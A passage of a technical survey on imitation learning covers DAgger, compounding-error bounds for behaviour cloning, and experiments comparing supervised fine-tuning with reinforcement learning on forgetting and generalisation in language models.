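During step 2, the expert normally labels the states without controlling the system. The algorithm can also let the expert take some actions in early rounds, because a poor first policy may reach states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, where the expert acts only in the first round, often works best. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert, Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert, and handwriting recognition. It outperformed earlier methods in both games and was competitive with the best existing results on handwriting.

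The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be put right. Let $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ be the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert finish the task. The recoverability parameter is the most that a single wrong action can cost:

$$u = \max_{s,a}\,\big[\,Q^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\big].$$

Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate $\epsilon'$ in the states the learner visits. Letting the learner act for one more step before the expert takes over can make the run worse only if the learner disagrees at that step, and then by at most $u$ points. Summing over all $H$ steps gives a total loss of at most $uH\epsilon'$. If a good driver can always undo a mistake while losing at most three points, then $u = 3$, and a learner with $\epsilon' = 0.01$ loses at most three points in 100 steps. If a mistake can be fatal, $u$ is close to $H$ and the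 bound is quadratic in $H$ again.

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger's loss is at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, a condition that neural networks don't generally meet. Also, $\epsilon_N$ can be larger than the $\epsilon$ in the cloning bound, because a learner of limited size may copy the expert well on the expert's own path but much less well on a collection that also includes the states earlier policies reached by mistake.

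DAgger is difficult to use in practice because the expert has to be available throughout training. Spencer and colleagues note that human experts find the labelling hard because they must give quick corrections without seeing them take effect. When the learner is a language model, a larger model can act as the expert and label text at any time. This use of token-level feedback on the learner's own outputs derives from DAgger.

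### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how much the learner loses after training on $n$ expert trajectories. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner can represent, and let $R$ be the largest total reward available in one trajectory. For a deterministic expert that belongs to $\Pi$, they prove that cloning with the usual logarithmic loss satisfies

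$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The horizon doesn't appear explicitly. If each step can earn a point, then $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, then $R = 1$ and the bound is the same for 50 steps as for 5,000. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner loses at most 14 percent of the available reward.

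The proof compares whole trajectories. One could run the expert and check whether the learner would have disagreed at any step, or run the learner and check whether the expert would have disagreed. Both checks find a disagreement with the same probability, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The expert's states alone are therefore enough to measure the chance that the learner ever deviates, and a learner that deviates loses at most $R$. Minimising the logarithmic loss finds the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. With enough demonstrations, the chance of any deviation becomes small, however long the task is.

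The trap example remains valid, but this kind of training makes it improbable. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner in that example would get the first step wrong in one run out of ten. A learner that had fitted 1,000 demonstrations, each showing the right first action, would be unlikely to make that mistake so often.

The result depends on the learner using the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does when it generates text. If the policy at each step has its own parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ grows linearly with $H$, and the quadratic growth returns for tasks where the learner can earn a point per step. Interactive querying can help in this case, because the bound for a version of DAgger contains $u$ in place of $R$.

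Foster and colleagues prove that, for policies with shared parameters, querying the expert can't improve on cloning without further assumptions. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and any single mistake loses at most one point. Yet every algorithm, even one that can query the expert, loses at least a constant times $H/n$ for some choice of expert and reward. This happens because the learner may not have seen enough to tell which of the two policies the expert follows.

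Querying the expert can still help on particular problems. In another construction by Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action is random and very complicated, but a simple second action corrects any mistake in it. Cloning has to learn the first action, which may take an enormous number of demonstrations, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a handful of episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles the common situation in which fixing a mistake is easier than never making one.

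An expert that samples its actions at random, as a language model usually does when it writes, is harder to imitate. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. In tasks that can earn a point per step, the number of demonstrations may also have to grow with the square of the horizon, $H^2$, and querying the expert doesn't remove this requirement in the worst case. When the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, the bound still doesn't depend on $H$.

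### The experiments on horizon

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in several environments. They gave each learner the same network architecture as its expert, with new random weights, so the learner could in principle represent the expert exactly. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most one for every horizon. Under the theory, the loss should then not grow with the horizon as long as the expert doesn't become more complicated.

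In Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, increasing the horizon from 50 to 500 steps had little effect on the gap between learner and expert. In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank slightly. The extra state-action pairs in longer demonstrations probably helped.

In the text experiment, by contrast, the gap to the expert grew with the length of the completion when the number of demonstrations was fixed. A small transformer had to complete strings of round, square and curly brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order, and it earned a reward only if the whole string was valid. Foster and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the task, because longer strings require a more complicated expert and therefore a larger $\Pi$. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also rose with length. In a simple driving task,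 both the gap and this measure rose only mildly.

The explanation is consistent with the theory, but the size of a network's weights only indirectly measures how hard its behaviour is to learn. The bracket task is the most relevant of these experiments to language models, and lengthening a real writing or reasoning task usually makes it more complicated. The absence of $H$ from the bound is therefore less reassuring for text than the Walker2d result might suggest.

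### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The bound that Foster and colleagues prove requires realisability, which here means that $\Pi$ contains the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when this assumption fails. They measure how far the learner's distribution over whole trajectories is from the expert's, using the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, which is zero for identical distributions and, unlike KL divergence, can't become infinite. They compare the trained policy with the best one the learner could have represented:

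$$D_H^2(\pi_\theta,\pi_E) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi,\pi_E) \;+\; (\text{a term that vanishes with more data}).$$

If $C$ is close to one, cloning finds nearly the best available policy. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for the logarithmic loss, $C$ can be on the order of $H$, even with unlimited data. It can be larger still if the learner gives almost no probability to some of the expert's actions. The lost reward scales with the square root of $C$, so for a response of 10,000 tokens it could be about 100 times the unavoidable loss.

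Suppose an expert writes 999 of every 1,000 responses in English and one in French, each 1,000 tokens long. A small learner can either write perfect English and hopeless French, or write both languages slightly wrongly. If hopeless French adds 5 to the loss on every token, it adds 5,000 on the rare French response, or 5 per response on average. If the compromise adds 0.003 on every token, it adds only 3 per response, so cloning selects it. Yet the English specialist matches the expert on 99.9 percent of responses, however long they are, while the compromise makes small errors throughout every response and drifts further from the expert overall as responses get longer.

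Changing the token-level loss doesn't solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that learns one step at a time, including any that sums a separate loss for each token, can multiply the best available policy's error by a factor of order $H$. As they acknowledge, the best available policy in that proof is already exponentially close to the expert, so this increase would hardly matter in practice. The proof also gives each step its own parameters, so it is less informative about real language models than the specific result for the logarithmic loss.

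In principle, the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. A method that compares candidate policies by the probabilities they give to complete trajectories achieves a constant $C$, whatever the horizon. But it needs the product of $H$ probability ratios and must search for a policy that compares well with every other policy in $\Pi$, which is impractical for large networks. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the dependence on $H$, even for a simple family of next-token models with fixed features. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor to about $H/K$ for any fixed $K$.

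These results concern how closely the learner matches the expert's whole distribution, which is a demanding goal. A learner that solves a problem by an unusual route may match that distribution poorly and still earn full reward. DAgger's bound concerns only lost reward and doesn't require $\Pi$ to contain the expert, so querying the expert can still help a limited learner whose mistakes are recoverable.

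### When actions are continuous

The proofs so far also assume that the learner can match the expert's action exactly. A language model can do this because tokens are discrete, but a robot that sets a motor to 0.5013 instead of 0.5 counts as disagreeing with the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth expert and still disagree with it every time. In that case, a bound that counts disagreements gives no useful guarantee.

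They go on to prove that small errors can grow exponentially. The result holds even when both the expert and the system are smooth, deterministic and very stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially if the system runs by itself or under the expert's control. If the best achievable error on the expert's states is $\epsilon_n$, then for some such system the loss during execution is at least a constant times

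$$\min\{\,1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ \text{a fixed cap}\,\}.$$

The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The cap depends on how sharply the learner's action may change with the state.

The construction uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two directions of movement, and near the point where the instability develops, the expert's data covers only one of them. Suppose the learner copies the expert in the demonstrated direction and responds to a small deviation in the other direction with an action $a$ times its size. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1+\mu+a$ in one system and by $a-(1-\mu/4)$ in the other, where $\mu$ is a small positive number. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if $a$ is below $-\mu$, and in the second only if $a$ is above $-\mu/4$. No value of $a$ meets both conditions, and the learner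 can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in.

Both systems are stable without control, so doing nothing would have been safe. In the first system, however, that stability depends on an interaction between the two directions, and the expert's action in the demonstrated direction cancels that interaction. The expert compensates with the right response in the other direction. A learner that copies only what it has seen also cancels the interaction, but it may not make the response needed to keep the system stable.

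Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this system. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when run. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies because the system was stable enough to absorb them. Diffusion policies, which can represent more complicated distributions over actions, did better than ordinary cloning. Action chunking, which executes several predicted actions before observing the state again, helped further. During a chunk, the learner can't react to its own drift, so it can't amplify that drift.

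The theorem covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the final policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and adds the same kind of noise everywhere. Its construction doesn't apply to more complicated policies. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for every kind of policy.

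If the expert's states vary enough to cover the neighbourhood of its usual path, ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth, and its loss grows at most linearly with the horizon for a given training error. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can provide this variety, because they push the expert slightly off course and the data then include how it recovers. Slightly disturbed demonstrations may therefore be better training data than perfectly clean ones.

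This is consistent with the Walker2d result, even though Walker2d also has continuous actions. The theorem guarantees that some stable systems are dangerous, but Walker2d need not be one of them.

### Easy benchmarks and harder problems

Spencer and colleagues divide these possibilities into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert, and with enough data its error falls to zero. In the hard regime, it can't represent the expert and also reaches states the expert never visits. The quadratic loss is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can query the expert.

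The regime between them, which they call Goldilocks, also has a learner that can't represent the expert, but here the expert visits every state that the learner visits at least occasionally. Let $c$ be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any state. Cloning then loses at most

$$\min\{\,c\,u\,H\epsilon,\ H^2\epsilon\,\}.$$

With $c = 10$, $u = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the bound is 10 points instead of 100. Spencer and colleagues propose reducing the loss further with a simulator and no new queries to the expert. They run the learner in the simulator to see which states it visits, then give demonstrations from those states more weight in training. If the estimated weights are accurate, the factor $c$ disappears from the bound. Discriminator methods also combine stored demonstrations with new runs of the learner, and they have their own horizon bounds.

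Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in this middle regime, but they found almost no way to test the idea on standard benchmarks. They trained experts with reinforcement learning, cloned them from 25 trajectories, and averaged the results over seven repetitions. The table shows five of their seven environments.

| Environment | Expert's reward | Cloned learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
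| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

Cloning came close to the expert on nearly every benchmark, so more elaborate methods had little to improve. Spencer and colleagues often got reasonable results from cloning where earlier papers had reported poor ones, by optimising better or using a different network. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see on real vehicles. Walker2d is one of these benchmarks, so its flat curve in later experiments by Foster and colleagues shows that the easy regime exists but is little evidence of how common it is.

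They ask for benchmarks with adjustable difficulty that use different kinds of model for the expert and the learner. They also recommend comparing new methods with well-tuned versions of cloning and DAgger, because a limited learner may be unable to match the expert's score and beating a random policy proves very little.

Researchers also disagree about why cloning fails in the braking example. Some attribute such failures to causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes an effect of the driver's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in the example is hidden from the learner, so cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model able to represent the expert. They blame the error left by limited data or a limited model, which feedback from the learner's own actions then concentrates where it does most harm. They agree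 that a cause truly hidden from the learner, which creates an imitation gap, would defeat cloning even with unlimited data.

A small language model trained on a larger one's text probably falls outside the easy regime, and which of the other two it belongs to depends partly on how the regimes are defined. Strictly, $c$ is finite, because an expert that samples its text could produce any prefix the learner writes. But each prefix is a separate state, and $c$ is at least the product of the two models' probability ratios along any prefix, which can be very large for a long response. Once $c\,u$ exceeds the horizon, the middle regime's bound is no better than the quadratic one.

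## How cloning affects generalisation and earlier skills

The bounds on compounding errors apply to the task the expert demonstrated, but training on demonstrations also changes how a learner performs on other tasks. A model fine-tuned on maths solutions may get better at programming or lose some of its ability to follow instructions. Experiments on language models have found both outcomes, and researchers disagree about how much the cloning loss is to blame.

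### What the cloning loss rewards

If the expert writes "Let n be the number of apples", cloning makes the learner less likely to write "Call the number of apples n", though either wording works equally well. The loss doesn't distinguish such details from the steps the answer depends on. Its gradient is largest on tokens to which the learner assigns low probability, so an unfamiliar phrase can change the weights more than a crucial step the learner would have taken anyway.

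In the example with two correct methods, the starting policy $\pi_0$ writes A with probability 0.01, B with 0.20 and a wrong solution with 0.79. Perfect cloning moves all the probability to A. The learner could become just as accurate by dropping its wrong solutions and keeping A and B in their old proportions, about 5 percent to 95. The KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs, is then much smaller:

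$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{A only}}\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{1}{0.01}\approx 4.6, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{A and B}}\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{1}{0.21}\approx 1.56.$$

Both figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A proof by Shenfeld and colleagues contains the general formula. If $S$ is the set of correct answers and $\pi$ writes nothing else, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{1}{\pi_0(S)}+D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big).$$

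The first term is the smallest shift that makes the learner always right. The second is the extra shift from changing the proportions among correct answers. For a learner that writes only A, the second term is $\ln 21\approx 3.04$, so about two thirds of the shift that cloning causes adds nothing to accuracy on this question. The extra shift could still be useful if A also solved harder problems on which B fails.

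### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that distance from the starting model determines how much a learner forgets. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The maths demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry ones from GPT-4o. For comparison, they trained the same models by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

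Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were each tested with dozens of settings, and their best trade-offs between the new task and older skills were compared. General benchmarks measured the language models' older skills, and opening and closing drawers measured the robot's. With reinforcement learning, these scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses in older skills, most sharply in maths. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry.

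To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task small enough to train to convergence many times. A network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies are perfectly accurate. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on those pictures. A quadratic curve in $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on the new task, fitted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 across both training methods. The same kind of fit gave 0.71 for the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved fitted forgetting much less closely, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.58 in the toy task.

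This divergence averages over the starting model's outputs, whereas the calculation for methods A and B averages over the new policy's. In the toy task, the second direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. But the two can differ greatly. In the example with two methods, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite for any perfectly accurate policy, because such a policy gives no probability to the wrong solutions that $\pi_0$ writes. If each new policy keeps 1 percent of its probability for the outputs it should drop, the divergence is 4.50 for the learner that writes A and 3.13 for the learner that keeps both methods, which is the same order as in the earlier calculation but with a narrower gap.

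Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the policy gradient converges to the fully accurate policy with the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. However, their forgetting curve uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and the theorem assumes a family of policies that neural networks don't generally form. The theorem therefore makes the observed conservatism plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

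Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO train on the learner's own samples and lower the probability of bad ones, while SFT does neither. To test these features separately on the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues added a simple on-policy method that trained only on the learner's correct samples, and an offline method, SimPO, that contrasted fixed correct responses with fixed incorrect ones. The on-policy method behaved much like GRPO and SimPO much like SFT, so the protection of earlier skills came from on-policy sampling, not from negative examples.

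Even on-policy sampling may matter only because it leads to a nearby policy. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the starting network, and they ran SFT on labels sampled from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. Their formula for the oracle minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,q)$ over accurate labellings $q$. This divergence is infinite as written, for the reason given above, but once the infinite part is left out, both directions of KL are minimised by keeping the correct labels in their old proportions. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. In these experiments, forgetting depended on the distribution the learner was trained towards, regardless of the training algorithm.

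### Fresh samples and old ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference in four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They tested it on the other two and on further benchmarks, including safety. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT data. For two of the trained models, the table shows the percentage points gained on the target task, followed by the average points lost on the others. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that uses the reward directly, without comparing it with a group average.

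| Learner | Target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
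| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following the most, so reinforcement learning doesn't always teach the new task better. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* also found this in maths, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 2.9 points with SFT but only 0.9 with GRPO. However, GRPO lowered the model's scores on general tests by only 2 points, compared with 8 for SFT.

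Chen and colleagues explain the difference using the learner's KL divergence from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, not from the starting policy. SFT on samples from $\pi^*$ minimises the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, while reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting policy minimises the reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so minimising it can make the learner miss some of the target's peaks, and one would therefore expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

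Simulations with bell curves showed when that expectation fails. The target had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. A learner that could form only one peak had to give up much of the old peak to cover the new one. It lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under the mode-seeking objective and 0.64 under the SFT objective. A learner with two peaks could move the second to the new task and leave the first in place. It lost little of the old overlap under the mode-seeking objective, but 0.12 under the SFT objective. When Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further away, the mode-seeking learner began to forget too, so its protection depends on the size of the mismatch.

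Language models can presumably represent many peaks, but the simulation gives only an intuition for how they behave. The link between reinforcement learning and $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ also depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. GRPO caused about as little forgetting without that penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instructions.

Lai and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2025. Chen and colleagues say it attributes the protection to an implicit regularising effect of the advantage estimate, while Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as learning from negative examples. Experiments by both Chen's and Shenfeld's groups count against it. REINFORCE has no advantage estimate, yet it caused no forgetting on knowledge or Countdown. On instructions, however, the Llama model lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO for nearly the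 same gain, so the advantage estimate may contribute to the protection.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues complicates the oracle result. They sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them for two passes through the data. Like the oracle's labels, the kept responses to each prompt were drawn in proportion to the starting model's probabilities for its correct answers. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Its KL from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

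This is probably because five responses represent a distribution over long texts very poorly, so repeated training fits those particular responses. The toy task, by contrast, had only ten possible labels. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen models, generating new responses at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. Data that starts close to the learner is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if training keeps reusing a small sample of it.

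KL also predicts forgetting less reliably in these experiments than in Shenfeld and colleagues' work. When the same small Llama model trained on the larger model's answers to knowledge questions, its KL rose to 48.4, but it lost only 28.9 points. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. Pooling the results may partly explain the modest correlation, since typical KL values differ more than tenfold between tasks.

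### New rules and harder problems

A learner can keep its old skills and still fail to apply a new one in unfamiliar conditions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a street-navigation task, then tested it with changed rules or images. In the game, the player must make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives percentage accuracy under the changed conditions, measured per step for the change of directions.

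| Change at test time | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, shown in images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, shown in images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

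SFT lowered accuracy in every row. But the comparison is between further SFT and reinforcement learning, both starting from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning from the original model failed because the model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. Reinforcement learning also could not rescue a model that had had too much SFT. The reinforcement learner also practised revising its answers after feedback from the verifier. In the card game, the gain under new rules was 6.0 points with up to ten attempts and only 0.5 with one, so some of the advantage came from learning to correct mistakes.

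Other researchers have reported similar results. *Reasoning Before Translation (2026)* lists studies of document classification, medical questions and translation in which reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT. In several later experiments, however, changing the SFT data or the length of training led to different conclusions.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced part of the failure to prompts that never varied. They trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". A Qwen learner solved 98 percent of these puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves. In a control test, the prompt renamed the moves but the scoring still accepted only the old names, and the learner solved 93 percent. It had kept the skill but was ignoring the part of the prompt that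 had never changed in training. When each training example named the moves with random words instead, the learner solved 84 to 92 percent of puzzles with unfamiliar names.

On the original card test, where jacks, queens and kings are worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised the Qwen learner's accuracy only from 6 to 7 percent, because the test also required arithmetic with numbers that were not in its training data. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations raised accuracy to 86 percent, and combining it with varied prompts raised accuracy to 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for reinforcement learning. However, the reasoning came from another Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the task by reinforcement learning. They also used the test conditions to choose each method's best checkpoint, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

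Training length can also change whether cloning appears to help or harm other skills. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,480 maths problems with long, correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. After one epoch, maths had improved, but several other skills had barely changed or had got worse. After eight epochs, accuracy had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on programming, from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on graduate-level science and from 64.2 to 68.9 percent on following instructions. Scores often fell early in training, when the model wrote very long answers, and recovered as the answers became shorter.

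Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9 percent on the science test, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8 percent. Reusing samples did harm in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the results don't conflict. Ren and colleagues started from a base model and measured mainly what it gained, whereas Chen and colleagues started from models with instruction-following and safety training to lose. Too much training eventually hurt Ren and colleagues' model too, and even maths scores fell with sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate.

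Ren and colleagues also found that the quality of the solutions mattered a great deal. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same maths problems lowered the model's programming score to 20.4 percent and its science score to 38.4 percent, both below the starting model's. Training on long solutions to Countdown, which involve little maths beyond arithmetic, raised the science score to 53.0 percent, which suggests that the model learned general habits such as checking and backtracking. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse when trained on the long maths solutions, much as the small learners in earlier experiments struggled with reasoning from strong experts.

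Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT simply because it trains on more data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and tested it on twelve other benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, though it worked better with solutions from the model already trained by reinforcement learning than with those from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model.

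Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, of which about 39,000 in total were correct. SFT on the same number of correct attempts came close to reinforcement learning's average on the other benchmarks. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts made the two methods roughly equal, perhaps because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain useful steps. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90 percent of its data came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from the stronger model.

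Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets helped by including uncommon solution methods. They had another model label the methods in each solution, and found that larger datasets included a greater number of rare methods and that the trained learners used these methods more often on other tasks. In the example with two methods, this would mean giving the learner demonstrations of both A and B.

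These results may partly reflect whether a model presents its answers in the expected form. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten choices per question, the model trained with SFT on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent. That is worse than guessing, so many of its answers probably weren't in a form the test could score.

These experiments undermine the claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Chu and colleagues showed that SFT can fail badly with a fixed prompt, but with suitable data and enough training, it can generalise as well as the reinforcement learning it was compared with. Some published comparisons also used faulty SFT baselines. However, the best SFT data in two of the re-examinations came from models trained by reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. In a matched comparison by Ren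 and colleagues, SFT on the larger model's solutions beat GRPO on five reasoning benchmarks, though they caution that the two methods used different amounts of computation.

There is stronger evidence that SFT on a fixed set of outputs tends to cause more forgetting, and this can happen even when reasoning improves. Training on long maths solutions improved Ren and colleagues' models but also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. After this training, 67.3 percent of responses to such requests contained self-justifications such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3 percent for the base model and 31.0 percent after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning.

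### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve generalisation by changing the loss instead of the data. Their starting point was the relation between cloning and the policy gradient. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes cloning as reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on reproducing the demonstration. For a demonstration $y^*$, one can write the cloning update as an average over the learner's own outputs:

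$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The numerator is a reward of one for an exact match and zero for anything else. The denominator makes that reward larger when the match is less likely. A demonstration of method A, which the learner writes with probability 0.01, has a weight of 100, while a demonstration of B would have a weight of 5. Wu and colleagues cancel the denominator by multiplying the loss by the learner's probability, one token at a time:

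$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t \text{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Here "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the probability in brackets as a fixed number. For an expert token with probability $p$, the reweighting shrinks the gradient on the token's score from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. The gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when $p=0.5$, and from 0.99 to about 0.01 when $p=0.01$, so the less likely token has almost no influence. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that are already plausible under the learner's policy and does little to make it copy odd wording or mistakes.

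The reweighted loss doesn't give credit to correct alternatives. If A and B are both correct but the expert writes only A, the loss still pushes the learner towards A and away from B, though more slowly than ordinary cloning does. It also introduces a bias when the expert's choices vary. The loss has the same gradient as the summed probability of the expert's tokens, and a learner maximises that sum by always choosing the expert's most common token. If an expert chose one word 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, ordinary cloning would reproduce those proportions, while the reweighted loss would eventually put all the probability on the first word.

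Lin and colleagues report that the correction improves generalisation. Ren and colleagues point out, however, that Wu and colleagues used training data of uneven quality. Ren and colleagues found that such data made their own models worse under ordinary SFT. Down-weighting surprising tokens should help most when many of them are errors or arbitrary wording. When they are steps the learner needs from the expert, down-weighting could prevent it from learning them. For example, if the learner gives the first step a probability of one in a million, the gradient for that step would be about a million times smaller than under ordinary cloning.

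## Rewards learned by a discriminator

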